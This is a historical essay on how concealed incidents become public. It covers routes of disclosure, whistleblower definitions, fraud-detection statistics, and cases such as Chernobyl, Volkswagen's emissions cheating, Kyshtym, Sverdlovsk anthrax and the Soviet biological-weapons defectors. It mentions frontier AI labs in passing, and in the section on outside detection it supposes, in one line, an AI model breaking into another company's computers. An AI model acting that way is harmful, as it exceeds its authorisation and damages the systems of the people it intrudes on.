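# Defectors, leakers and whistleblowers: how concealed incidents reach the public

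## How a concealed incident comes to light

A concealed incident is a harmful or dangerous event or programme that those responsible know about and keep from the public. States have concealed nuclear accidents, epidemics, weapons laboratories and surveillance. Companies have concealed accounting fraud, product defects and research on the harm their products do. Some of these incidents came to light because outsiders noticed traces of them. Others did so only because of an insider, someone who knew about the incident through work inside the responsible state or company, and who chose to talk. Concealment is now also a concern at frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because much of what could go wrong there would happen on the company's own computers, in front of its own staff.

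An incident is concealed when someone knows about it and withholds that knowledge from the public. A manufacturer that has not noticed a fault in its product is not concealing it, and neither is a ministry that reports an accident in a bulletin nobody reads. The event itself may still be visible. For example, a whole town can see dead fish in the river while only the managers of the chemical works upstream know what killed them.

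### Four steps to public knowledge

A concealed incident usually comes to light through four events: discovery, attribution, publication and proof of knowledge. In the case of the river, discovery happens when an angler finds the fish, so someone outside knows that something has happened. Attribution establishes who or what caused an event that somebody has already noticed, and here it happens when a laboratory matches the solvent in the water to the works. Publication, when the public hears, is a separate event because the laboratory may send its result to a ministry that withholds it. Proof of knowledge may come long after the town reads about the leak, when it learns that the managers had known for months and the public begins to see the accident as a concealed incident.

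These steps can come years apart or out of order, and some never happen. They also require different evidence. Water samples, seismograph readings or odd movements in a share price may be enough for discovery and attribution. Proof of knowledge normally requires inside evidence, such as a memo, the minutes of a meeting or the word of someone who was in the room.

Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, is a case where the public treated separate steps in the exposure as one. The press called Sherron Watkins, a vice-president, the Enron whistleblower. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), who traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came out in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* because they were looking for whoever first set off the scandal's exposure. Both attributions are defensible. Watkins had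 warned the chairman, Kenneth Lay, in an August 2001 memo, which was evidence of what the company's leaders knew. A reporter could not have established that from the published accounts.

### The routes

External detection occurs when people outside the organisation discover an incident from the traces it left. Scientists do this with instruments, and journalists and speculators do it by reading company accounts. Victims, such as patients who fall ill or customers whose money has gone, also detect that something is wrong, though often without knowing the cause.

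Official inspection and compelled disclosure depend on legal power. An inspector can enter a plant, an auditor can ask for the books, and a court can order a company to produce its emails. These powers can produce proof that an organization knew about an incident, without any insider's consent. But somebody must first have a reason to look, and an agency that finds something may keep it confidential.

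Self-disclosure means that the organisation responsible for an incident makes it public. The disclosure may not be voluntary. In the American fraud cases, Dyck and colleagues found that most companies that revealed their own fraud did so around a change of management or a financial crisis that forced a restructuring, so the people who disclosed the fraud were often not those who had hidden it. Governments also pass secrets to reporters on purpose. The resulting story looks like a leak, but it is self-disclosure if the leadership approved it.

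The remaining route is disclosure by an insider without the organisation's consent. In practice the routes overlap: an employee's letter may prompt an inspection, and a newspaper's discovery may begin with a phone call it never mentions.

### Defectors, leakers and whistleblowers

The everyday words for insiders who speak imply moral judgments. The CIA's *Wanted a Word*, an article on the vocabulary of defection, finds "a connotation of dishonorable motives" even in the fairly mild "defector", while "whistleblower" is close to a compliment. Definitions based on conduct are steadier. They depend on whom the insider speaks to, whether the employer's permission or the law covers the disclosure, and whether the insider hands over records.

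| | Speaks to | Authorised or legally protected? | Hands over records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | The government of a rival state | No; usually a crime at home, with protection only from the receiving state | Sometimes; may bring only memory |
| Leaker | The press or the public | Not authorised; legal protection uncertain | Yes |
| Whistleblower | Someone able to act, inside or outside the organisation | Often protected, if the insider uses a channel the law recognises | Sometimes |

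A defector is an insider who leaves a state for a rival one and tells its government what he or she knows. Soviet authorities used the word far more broadly, applying it to anyone who sought asylum abroad, including dancers and seamen, according to the encyclopedia entry *Defectors, Soviet Era*. Most dancers had no secrets to reveal. In the *Introduction* to his book on early Soviet defectors, Riehle (2020) writes that defectors reveal the inner workings of their former country if they held a position of trust there.

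A leaker passes records to the press or public without authorisation. A whistleblower reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. *Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) provides the scholarly definition, in which present or former members of an organisation disclose "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to people or bodies that may be able to do something about them. According to Near and Miceli, whistleblowers lack the authority to stop the practice, may remain anonymous, and may hold a job, such as internal auditor, that requires such reports.

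Near and Miceli also record a dispute over whether internal complaints count as whistleblowing. Some earlier writers reserved the term for people who go outside the organisation. Others included internal complaints, at least those that go past the immediate supervisor. Near and Miceli leave the difference between internal and external complaints as a matter for research. There is a practical argument for the broader usage, because the American Constitution Society (2018) puts the share of employees who raise concerns internally first at over 95 per cent. An internal complaint does not immediately inform the public, but if managers ignore it, it remains on file as evidence that they knew.

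American law also protects federal employees who make internal or external disclosures, provided they reasonably believe that the information is evidence of, for example, a violation of law or gross mismanagement. This protection is weaker in national security work, where secrecy is greatest. *In Defense of National Security Whistleblowers*, by the Project On Government Oversight, points out that national security staff can still face prosecution and that contractors have weaker protection than other workers. It discusses a proposal by the law professor Yochai Benkler for a criminal defence covering "accountability leaks", unauthorised disclosures meant to expose systemic problems in national security institutions. The proposal makes sense only because a disclosure that the law treats as a leak can still be whistleblowing in substance.

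One person can therefore fit two definitions:

- Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet biologist who told Britain about a secret weapons programme in 1989, was a defector and, on Near and Miceli's wording, a whistleblower.
- Edward Snowden, who gave American surveillance records to journalists in 2013, was a leaker whom many people also call a whistleblower.
- Frances Haugen took Facebook's internal research to a regulator, as a whistleblower does, and to a newspaper, as a leaker does.

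### Base rates from corporate fraud

Nobody has counted secret weapons programmes or hidden product defects well enough to say how often each route brings them to light. The best counts are of corporate fraud, thanks to lawsuits, share prices and professional investigators.

Dyck and colleagues (*Journal of Finance*, 2010) began with 2,171 American shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004. They kept domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets, then excluded suits that judges had dismissed, settlements under $3 million and several other classes of doubtful case, which left 216. For each case, they read about 800 news articles to identify who first brought the matter to light. As a check, they looked at share prices, which fell by about 20 per cent on average in the two days around the date they had picked for the revelation. The frauds remain allegations because the companies settled,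 almost always without admitting anything.

Of the 216 cases, the company's own management or board revealed 64. Among the other 152, employees were the largest single group with 17 per cent, followed by short sellers (traders who profit when a share falls) with 14.5 per cent, financial analysts with 14 per cent, and the media and industry regulators with 13 per cent each. Auditors managed 10.5 per cent and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices the markets, 7 per cent. Sorting all 216 by route gives a slightly different picture:

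| Route | Who revealed the fraud | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| External detection | Short sellers, analysts, media, clients and competitors, shareholders, law firms | 80 | 37% |
| Self-disclosure | Management or board | 64 | 30% |
| Official inspection | Industry regulators and other agencies, auditors, the SEC | 46 | 21% |
| Insiders | Employees | 26 | 12% |

The employees' figure is probably too low. Dyck and colleagues credited the media only when the story named no other source, and they concede that an employee may have secretly tipped off the reporter or any of the other detectors. The short sellers' figure is partly inferred, because these traders seldom announce themselves. Dyck and colleagues reassigned a case to short sellers when bets against the share had been abnormally high in the months before the news.

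The share of frauds revealed by each group varies with the industry, the period and how the cases are weighted. In health care, where a person who reports fraud against the government can collect 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered, employees revealed 41 per cent of the externally detected frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. After Congress tightened the rules on auditing in 2002, the auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 per cent. When the study weights cases by the fines and settlements paid, the media's share rises to almost a quarter, while the employees' share hardly changes.

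Insiders look more important in *Occupational Fraud 2026*, the latest survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body. Its members described the largest fraud each had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, which produced 2,402 usable cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43 per cent of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55 per cent of the tips, customers 21 per cent and vendors 11 per cent, so employ tips uncovered roughly 24 per cent of all the frauds. The typical fraud had run for twelve months before anyone caught it.

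That is about double the employees' 12 per cent in the older study, but the two figures measure different things. ACFE counts frauds that people commit against their own employer. The employer is the victim, wants to find out, and in most cases runs a hotline for reports. Frauds the employer discovers also rarely become public: the media heard about 1 per cent of the cases, and of the organisations that did not go to the police, 35 per cent gave fear of bad publicity as a reason. In a concealed incident, the employer is the one hiding something. The shareholder lawsuits are a closer comparison, but even they overstate outsiders' chances of detecting a concealed incident, because listed companies publish accounts every quarter and short sellers can make money by finding flaws in them, while few people would profit from finding a hidden laboratory.

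### The cases that nobody caught

All these percentages describe concealment that failed. Dyck and colleagues note that their data omit frauds that nobody caught and frauds that somebody stopped before they became public. The second group includes the successes of internal whistleblowing, because a manager who listens and fixes the problem leaves no scandal to count. The uncaught frauds are the more serious gap, and their number seems at first impossible to measure.

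The same three economists, Dyck, Morse and Zingales, estimated it in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023) by using the fall of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. About a fifth of large listed American companies were Andersen clients in 2001. After the Enron scandal they had to find new auditors, and reporters and short sellers searched their accounts for similar frauds. The study covers only frauds that began before the end of November 2001, so that the new scrutiny could expose them but could not have deterred them.

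Let *f* be the share of companies committing fraud, *d* the chance that a fraud comes out in normal times, and *e* the higher chance under the scrutiny that Andersen's clients faced. Frauds then come out at the rate *f* × *d* among other companies and *f* × *e* among Andersen's clients. Dividing the first rate by the second removes the unknown *f* and leaves *d*/*e*. Because *e* is at most 1, *d*/*e* is at least *d*, so the ratio is an upper limit on the normal chance of detection.

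The ceiling on the share of frauds detected is between 0.29 and 0.52, depending on how one defines misconduct. The economists' best estimate is 0.33, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45, so about two frauds in three stay hidden, and possibly more. They estimate that 10 per cent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. These estimates depend on the assumption that Andersen's clients had been no more likely to commit fraud than other companies. If they had been more likely, the method would exaggerate how much fraud stays hidden. Earlier accounting studies compared Andersen's clients with similar companies and found no such difference, which is decent support for the assumption, though not proof.

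If employees reveal 12 per cent of the frauds that come out, and between a third and a half of frauds come out, then employees reveal roughly 4 to 6 per cent of all frauds at large companies. This estimate is rough because it combines two samples with different definitions. The frauds that stay hidden probably also differ in kind. When only two people know about a fraud and it never affects the published accounts, other employees and short sellers have nothing to detect, so the datasets over-represent schemes with many participants and visible traces.

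Famous cases of state secrecy have the same defect in a worse form. Every well-known defector or leaker comes from a concealment that failed, and weapons programmes have no equivalent of the Arthur Andersen case. The closest is the opening of a fallen regime's archives, which is rare and never complete. These cases therefore can't be used to estimate how likely a secret is to last. They can still be used to examine who supplied each of the four steps in an incident that came out, and whether anyone else could have.

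## Disasters found from outside

An outsider can find a concealed incident without inside help if three conditions hold. The event has to leave a trace that the organisation cannot contain or destroy, such as fallout, exhaust fumes or a cluster of deaths. Somebody beyond the organisation's control has to be measuring the right thing in the right place. And the trace has to carry enough information for that person to work out where it came from. The same conditions apply to a leaking reactor and to an AI model that breaks into another company's computers. Meeting them allows an outsider to discover the incident and identify its source, but proving that the organisation knew about it requires other evidence.

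### Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on the night of 25 to 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government kept quiet about it. On the morning of 28 April, employees' contaminated shoes set off radiation monitors at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear power plant. According to the Kyiv Post, the managers suspected a leak at their own plant and sent about 800 people to an assembly point ten kilometres away, but found none.

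Sweden's national authorities traced the fallout to a Soviet reactor about three hours after hearing of the alarm, according to the chronology in the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986). The radiation protection institute learned of the alarm at around 10 a.m. Sweden's defence research institute, which ran a network of air samplers built to detect nuclear weapons tests, heard at 12.15 and immediately analysed the latest filter from its Stockholm station. The mixture of isotopes on the filter showed that the fission products had built up over months in a reactor rather than forming in an instant in a bomb. Weather data showed that the air over Stockholm had come from Ukraine, Belarus and the Baltic republics, which excluded every Swedish plant and left five candidate sites in the Soviet Union, including Chernobyl. The defence scientists reported this at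 about 1 p.m.

Christer Persson, a meteorologist at the Swedish weather service, traced the air back to the south-western Soviet Union on his own initiative and without telling his superiors. He told the Kyiv Post that he began to doubt his calculation when Moscow denied any accident. The Soviet government announced the accident that evening, less than three days after the explosion.

Although all three conditions held, the discovery came a day later than it might have. Sweden had 25 permanent gamma-ray stations dating from the era of atmospheric bomb tests. Readings at some of them had started to rise on 27 April, but the radiation institute began to collect the stations' data systematically only after the alarm at Forsmark. No insider helped the Swedes, and they could not tell which of the five sites had failed, or why, until the Soviet government told them.

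### Volkswagen

From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the full pollution controls on only during the test. About 482,000 cars had the software, according to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a 2015 announcement by the California Air Resources Board and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The cars emitted the extra pollution on public roads for years before anyone measured it, as regulators ran their standard tests in laboratories, where the software kept the cars clean.

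The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, wanted to know how diesel cars performed in ordinary driving. The people who tested the cars on the road were not looking for fraud. According to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), engineers at West Virginia University, the first contact about the project came in November 2012. The engineers proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000. Thiruvengadam (2019), who carried out the road tests, says serendipity played a major role.

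According to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015), the team drove three diesel cars around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco with a measuring system the size of a couple of shoe boxes. The ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road, and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car met the standard except on hilly rural roads, where it exceeded the limit by a factor of about ten. Both Volkswagens passed when they were tested on rollers in CARB's laboratory.

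This gap between road and laboratory results identified the manufacturer at once, but a technical fault could also have caused it, and Volkswagen used that ambiguity. Its employees learned of the results in March 2014, two months before the university team published them, according to the statement of facts in the company's plea agreement with the US Department of Justice. Supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. For more than a year the company blamed driving patterns and technical issues, and offered regulators "fixes" that would not have removed the cause.

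The regulators then threatened to withhold approval from the 2016 models. On 18 August 2015, supervisors approved a script for continuing the concealment at the next day's meeting with CARB. An employee departed from the script and told the officials that the cars treated their exhaust differently when tested on rollers. Volkswagen formally admitted the cheating on 3 September, and the EPA informed the public on 18 September. The admission came about sixteen months after the tests were published, whereas the Soviet announcement came one day after the Forsmark alarm.

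The employee who ignored the script was a whistleblower, whose disclosure finished what outsiders had begun, working out what was responsible. The disclosure probably did more to save weeks or months than to change the outcome, because the regulators could have kept refusing to approve new cars until they had a believable explanation.

The proof that Volkswagen knew about the cheating came from the company's own records. On the day he learned of the study, a Volkswagen manager in Michigan wrote to a colleague, "It should first be decided whether we are honest," according to the criminal complaint quoted by Automotive Fleet. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi deleted thousands of documents in 2015, many of which the company later recovered.

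### Kyshtym

On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a secret plutonium plant near the town of Kyshtym in the Urals. The historian Thomas Rabl, in *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957 and the Politics of the Cold War*, puts the contaminated area at 20,000 square kilometres, with 270,000 inhabitants. The Soviet government first admitted the accident in June 1989. It gave the area as about 400 square miles (roughly 1,000 square kilometres) and said that 10,000 people had left their homes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*. The two areas presumably differ because they use different thresholds for contamination.

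The Western public heard almost nothing about the accident for nineteen years, even though radioactive land is a very durable trace. A Copenhagen newspaper reported a catastrophic accident in April 1958 but connected it with weapons tests, and an Austrian paper mentioned an accident at a Soviet atomic plant in 1959. Neither report led to anything further. Then *Two decades of dissidence* (Medvedev, 1976), a *New Scientist* article, described an explosion of buried nuclear waste that had killed hundreds. Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet geneticist living in exile in Britain, was writing about the politics of Soviet science, and he mentioned the explosion in passing to explain why nuclear physicists had turned against the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. He dated it to 1958, named the wrong town and cited no evidence.

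Western experts did not believe Medvedev. The chairman of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority called the story "a figment of the imagination", according to Time's *A Mysterious Wasteland*. Medvedev responded by searching Soviet scientific journals, reasoning that ecologists there would have studied such a large contaminated area. He found more than 100 papers on the effects of supposedly artificial contamination in lakes, fields and forests. The plants and animals in the papers indicated where the scientists had worked. Incidental figures on radioactivity in lakes and streams let him estimate how far the contamination extended and roughly what had caused it, according to Understanding Society's *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019).

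Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee repeated the exercise with over 150 papers. They concluded that a major airborne release had occurred near the town of Kasli in the winter of 1957 to 1958, a finding that The Christian Science Monitor's *USSR nuclear accident 'confirmed'* reported in July 1980. The papers were good corroboration of the contamination but weaker evidence of its cause, because they recorded where radioactivity had ended up, not how it got there.

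That left room for Soran and Stillman (1982), in *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster*, written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, to accept that the land was contaminated but deny that an accident was the cause. They blamed years of carelessness, saying that the plant's reactors had discharged radioactive cooling water into the small Techa river and that acid smoke from a 150-metre chimney had killed the vegetation. Their eyewitness, Lev Tumerman, had driven through the area in 1960 and seen razed villages and a sign telling drivers not to stop, but he made clear that he had heard of an explosion only from local people. The Soviet admission later showed that Soran and Stillman were wrong about the explosion, though they were right that the question of cause needed an answer from the Soviet side.

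Medvedev was only partly an outsider. He had turned down a job studying the radiobiology of the contaminated region because it came with a ban on publication, and he knew which former colleagues had accepted. The journals were open to anybody, but a reader had to know about the accident already to see what the papers had in common.

American intelligence had known of it for much longer. In May 1958 the CIA reported an accident, based on what Soviet staff and visitors were saying at the Brussels world fair, according to a government file published by The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified records. Informants and aerial photographs had given the agency a clear picture by 1960, Rabl writes on the Environment & Society Portal. The agency published none of this. In November 1977 a citizens' group obtained 14 CIA documents under the Freedom of Information Act, while the agency withheld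 15 more, according to NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*. An internal CIA memo the following October accepted that Medvedev's writings were "undoubtedly based on events related to the Kyshtym accident" but advised against releasing an unclassified account.

A rival government that detects an incident may have its own reasons to keep it secret. Rabl explains the silence as a wish to protect the young American nuclear industry and to avoid questions about Hanford, the similar plutonium complex in Washington State. "Clear picture" may be too generous, because the memo described some of the reports already released as low-quality intelligence and wrongly called the event a reactor accident. But the agency evidently knew that something serious had happened and roughly where. An outside body had discovered the accident within months and attributed it, at least approximately,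 within three years, yet the public still had to wait for an exile's magazine article.

### Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 people in the southern part of Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals, began to die of anthrax. The disease normally affects livestock, but people can catch it through the skin, by eating infected meat, or by breathing in spores. The dispute that followed was about how the victims had caught it, because infected meat would suggest a farm as the source and inhaled spores would suggest Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the same part of the city.

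The first reports came from émigrés. In October 1979 a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt printed a brief story about a germ accident. The CIA heard from another émigré that 40 to 60 people had died, but judged the evidence insufficient. After more detailed stories appeared early in 1980, American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring, according to the National Security Archive's introduction to the declassified files. They found what looked like roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and signs of a visit by the Soviet defence minister. Nobody had recognised the significance of this evidence when it was collected.

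The Soviet government said the victims had eaten tainted meat. This cover story was plausible because anthrax had been present in the region's animals since before 1917, and livestock south of the city had died of it that spring. Foreigners could not enter Sverdlovsk to check.

American intelligence rejected the story, but the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, whom the CIA had asked to examine the evidence, was unconvinced by the agency's alternative explanation. The CIA's information came mostly from second-hand reports by Soviet doctors, and an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. The deaths had also continued for weeks, although doctors then thought that inhaled anthrax took two to six days to cause illness. The analysts proposed two waves, the first from spores in the air and the second from meat the spores had contaminated. In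 1988 Soviet physicians toured the United States with a detailed account of 96 cases, all of them from infected animals or meat. Meselson called their account "completely plausible" and told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence favoured it.

Autopsies could show whether the victims had inhaled anthrax, since inhaled anthrax causes characteristic damage between the lungs. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, but local pathologists had kept notes and preserved tissue from 42 autopsies. Their findings appeared in an American journal in March 1993, and Meselson (1993), in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic*, accepted that the victims had inhaled the spores. Decades later, scientists recovered the bacterium's genome from the preserved tissue, according to Medical Xpress' *Soviet anthrax pathogen genome autopsy* (2016).

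An official admission had come in the meantime. Soviet officials had decided in 1989 to keep to the natural explanation, according to *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010). But in February 1992 Boris Yeltsin, by then president of Russia and in 1979 the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region, privately told President George Bush that an accident at a weapons facility had caused the outbreak. In May he told a newspaper that the KGB had admitted the military's responsibility. He gave no details and was repeating what others had told him. The chairman of his own disarmament committee soon expressed doubts.

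The best proof comes from *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994), which is based on visits to the city in 1992 and 1993. The team interviewed relatives and survivors, read gravestones, and compared what they learned with hospital lists, the pathologists' notes and an official list of the dead. They identified 11 survivors and 66 people who had died, far fewer than the thousand or more deaths that had been rumoured.

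The team knew both the home and workplace of 66 of these 77 patients, and mapped where each had probably been in the daytime during the first week of April. Sixty of these locations were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Nine of the patients lived and worked outside the strip, but five of them had attended army reserve classes inside it, starting on Monday 2 April. Airport records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day, and at no other time between the start of the classes and the first illness. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

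If tainted meat had been the cause, the cases would have been distributed according to where the meat was sold and cooked, not where the wind blew, so it's hard to see how the Soviet explanation could fit this map. The long series of deaths could also be explained without a second wave, because spores had stayed alive in monkeys' lungs for many weeks in experiments. The longest fatal incubation at Sverdlovsk was 43 days.

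The amount released remained in dispute. Meselson and colleagues estimated between a few milligrams and nearly a gram, which could have come from defensive research allowed by the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. American military experts thought it must have been kilograms. Investigators could use the map to establish the place and day of the leak, but not the laboratory's purpose.

Much of this evidence depended on people inside the Soviet state:

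| Evidence | Who supplied it | Did it need an insider? |
|---|---|---|
| First reports of deaths | Émigrés and, at second hand, Soviet doctors | Yes |
| Roadblocks and trucks at Compound 19 | American satellites and intercepts | No, but analysts looked closely only after the reports |
| Wind on 2 April | Airport data archived in Colorado | No |
| Damage from inhaled spores | Pathologists in the city | Yes |
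| Names and addresses of the dead | A list compiled from KGB records, passed on by a Russian legislator | Yes |
| Victims' movements | Relatives, friends and survivors | No, but the team needed permission to enter the city |
| Cause of the leak | People involved in the weapons programme, who said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter | Yes |

The doctors and pathologists were insiders only in a loose sense. They knew about the deaths through their work in state hospitals and did not need to know anything about Compound 19. American intelligence analysts had reached broadly the right conclusion by 1980 without the autopsies or the list of names, but they could not persuade a sceptical scientist, let alone the Soviet government's defenders. The insiders first told the analysts where to look, and more than a decade later supplied evidence that others could check.

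### The same leak with the wind blowing the other way

Suppose that the filter had gone missing on a day when the wind carried the spores away from the city and into open country. (Not every change of wind would have helped. Compound 19 stood in the south of Sverdlovsk, and a southerly wind might have killed many more people.)

Some sheep would still have died. At Abramovo, the farthest of the six villages, the actual leak killed seven sheep and a cow, and villagers remembered no human cases. Vets confirmed anthrax there within weeks, but because the disease was native to the region, they would have had little reason to suspect anything but an ordinary outbreak. Without dead factory workers, there would have been no autopsies and no list of victims. Émigrés would have had no epidemic to describe in Frankfurt, and American analysts would have had no reason to return to the previous spring's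 satellite images, which might have shown no roadblocks anyway. Vets would have recorded the animal deaths, but almost certainly no one would have traced them to the leak, and Soviet officials could have reported them truthfully without revealing it.

At Kyshtym, the wind blew north-east, away from the closed city that served the plant, according to Sky History's *Kyshtym disaster*. But the cloud crossed inhabited farmland and left radioactivity that ecologists could measure for years. If the wind at Compound 19 had also blown away from the city, a few dead sheep would not have left comparable evidence. The leak would probably have stayed secret until somebody who knew about the filter talked.

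## Defectors and the Soviet biological weapons programme

Compound 19, the source of the Sverdlovsk anthrax, was an army facility. The Soviet Union also had a second, larger biological weapons network, Biopreparat, which was disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Its accidents were contained indoors, where foreign satellites and air samplers could not detect them. When a scientist at its Siberian virus institute died of Marburg virus in the late 1980s, the news spread through the network by word of mouth. Most of what the outside world knows about Biopreparat comes from people who worked there, above all the defectors Vladimir Pasechnik, who reached Britain in October 1989, and Ken Alibek, who reached the United States in the autumn of 1992.

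### A civilian network with a military purpose

The British weapons inspector David Kelly (2002) writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* that Biopreparat dates from 1973 and that its civilian status was cover for developing and producing weapons. In his memoir *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), Alibek counts more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. Pasechnik put the staff at 25,000. Much of the network was intended to be activated in a war. In *The Dead Hand*, a lecture on his book of the same name, the journalist David Hoffman (2011) says the plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tons of anthrax within eight months of an order from Moscow.

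Employees of the Soviet biological weapons programme heard different accounts of its purpose depending on their clearance. Those at the lowest level heard that their institute did civilian research, and about 15 per cent of the work was civilian, which gave people nearby visible evidence for the story. A second group heard that they were developing defences against enemy germ weapons. Only those with the highest clearance were officially told that the weapons were for attack. At Vector, the Siberian virus institute, about 30 of the 4,200 employees had that clearance. Many more must have guessed, and one senior scientist later scoffed at the idea that anyone could have missed the purpose. But a defector who had only guessed could offer a foreign government little evidence, and very few employees could have given a full account.

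The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and it took effect in 1975. The treaty banned states from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons, but it allowed research for defence and provided for no inspections. Britain's draft had banned research and included some means of verification, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both. According to Hoffman, President Nixon privately called the treaty a "silly biological warfare thing which doesn't mean anything" on the day he signed it.

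Even inspectors would have struggled to identify a weapons programme, because the equipment used to grow anthrax can also be used to make vaccines and pesticides. In a declassified assessment, the CIA judged that the Soviet Union could limit itself to work that looked defensive and still produce enough agent for weapons within months of deciding to do so.

Western governments already suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme and had complained to Moscow. The U.S. State Department's *Demarche to Soviets on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)* (1989), a cable about one such protest, went to the embassy in Moscow five months before Pasechnik defected. Christopher Davis, then on Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff, says in the Frontline interview *Dr. Christopher Davis* that his colleagues had "quite a lot of the bones" but little detail about weapons. Academics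 doubted even that much, and officials wanted to be very sure before accusing Moscow publicly.

### Pasechnik leaves

According to Urban (1993), in *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret*, Pasechnik was 38 when he got the chance to head his own institute in Leningrad. Nobody told him directly what the Institute of Ultra-Pure Biopreparations was for. He worked it out from top-secret documents that reached him, and says he learned of the treaty violation only after he had defected. Because the institute was in the middle of a city, its scientists used harmless vaccine strains to study how to turn germs into weapons, while other sites handled the lethal versions. They worked first on tularaemia and, from 1985, on plague. They also developed processing equipment for the production plants and analysed whether cruise missiles could deliver the agents. Pasechnik therefore knew the research and the work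 of several sister institutes well, but had no direct experience of production.

In October 1989 Pasechnik visited a French maker of pharmaceutical equipment and did not return, becoming the first person to defect from Biopreparat. According to Alibek, who had approved the trip, a colleague who had travelled with Pasechnik flew back on the Saturday and found Pasechnik's wife waiting at the airport. By Monday the institute's deputy director was on the telephone to headquarters in Moscow. Urban writes that Pasechnik defected during a business trip to Britain, but Alibek was better placed to know where Pasechnik had been sent.

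Pasechnik told Urban that he had acted because the work on antibiotic-resistant plague disgusted him and he wanted to help stop the programme. Alibek gave a different but compatible account, remembering Pasechnik as a depressed man in his early fifties who faced compulsory retirement at 55 and wondered whether he had accomplished what he wanted to.

Davis says his heart sank when he read the first message about Pasechnik's information, because it showed that much of the programme was strategic, aimed at whole countries and not just at armies in the field. Plague and smallpox suited that purpose because they spread from person to person. Months of debriefing provided details of a secret network that had grown continuously since the early 1970s. The British brought in the Americans "extremely early on", as they normally did, and the reports went up to Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and President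 George Bush.

According to Kelly, Britain and the United States had built up an impressive catalogue of intelligence by the mid-1980s, but only Pasechnik's defection made it credible enough to persuade senior policy makers to act. They were still slow to do so. When Bush met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Malta in early December 1989, he did not mention biological weapons.

### The protest and the Kremlin's answer

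A third insider, Vitaly Katayev, made it possible to follow the Soviet side. He was an arms specialist on the staff of the Communist Party's Central Committee and collected thousands of pages of internal papers. Hoffman published several that deal with the cover-up.

After Pasechnik defected, Soviet officials expected questions and disagreed about how to answer them. On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry sent 15 people a draft resolution that proposed telling the West that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation, and exchanging some information with the United States. Five days later the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that there had been no accident at the military compound and that an exchange would contradict every previous Soviet denial. The next day the deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, withdrew the passage, calling it "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Two Central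 Committee staff members, one of them Katayev, complained that Karpov had had no right to disclose such things by circulating the draft.

The British and American ambassadors, Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, delivered their joint protest in Moscow on 14 May 1990, saying they had information about a large secret programme. (Alibek dates the protest to late 1989, but the Kremlin papers confirm the 1990 date.) According to Alibek and Handelman, Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, Anatoly Chernyaev, replied that there were three possibilities: the information was wrong, Gorbachev knew and had not told him, or neither of them knew.

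By the next day, Gorbachev had a letter about the programme from Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry. Zaikov had written it at Gorbachev's request and also sent it to the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. He conceded that by 1985 the military had 12 formulations and the means to use them. But his history of the programme was very selective, and Hoffman takes the letter as evidence that Soviet officials were lying to one another, the president included, as well as to the world. It remains unclear how much Gorbachev had known before then.

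Two days later Shevardnadze took James Baker, the American secretary of state, to visit the monastery at Zagorsk, a town that was also home to the army's virus weapons institute. Baker handed him a paper on the programme in the car. Shevardnadze said he didn't think it could be true but would check.

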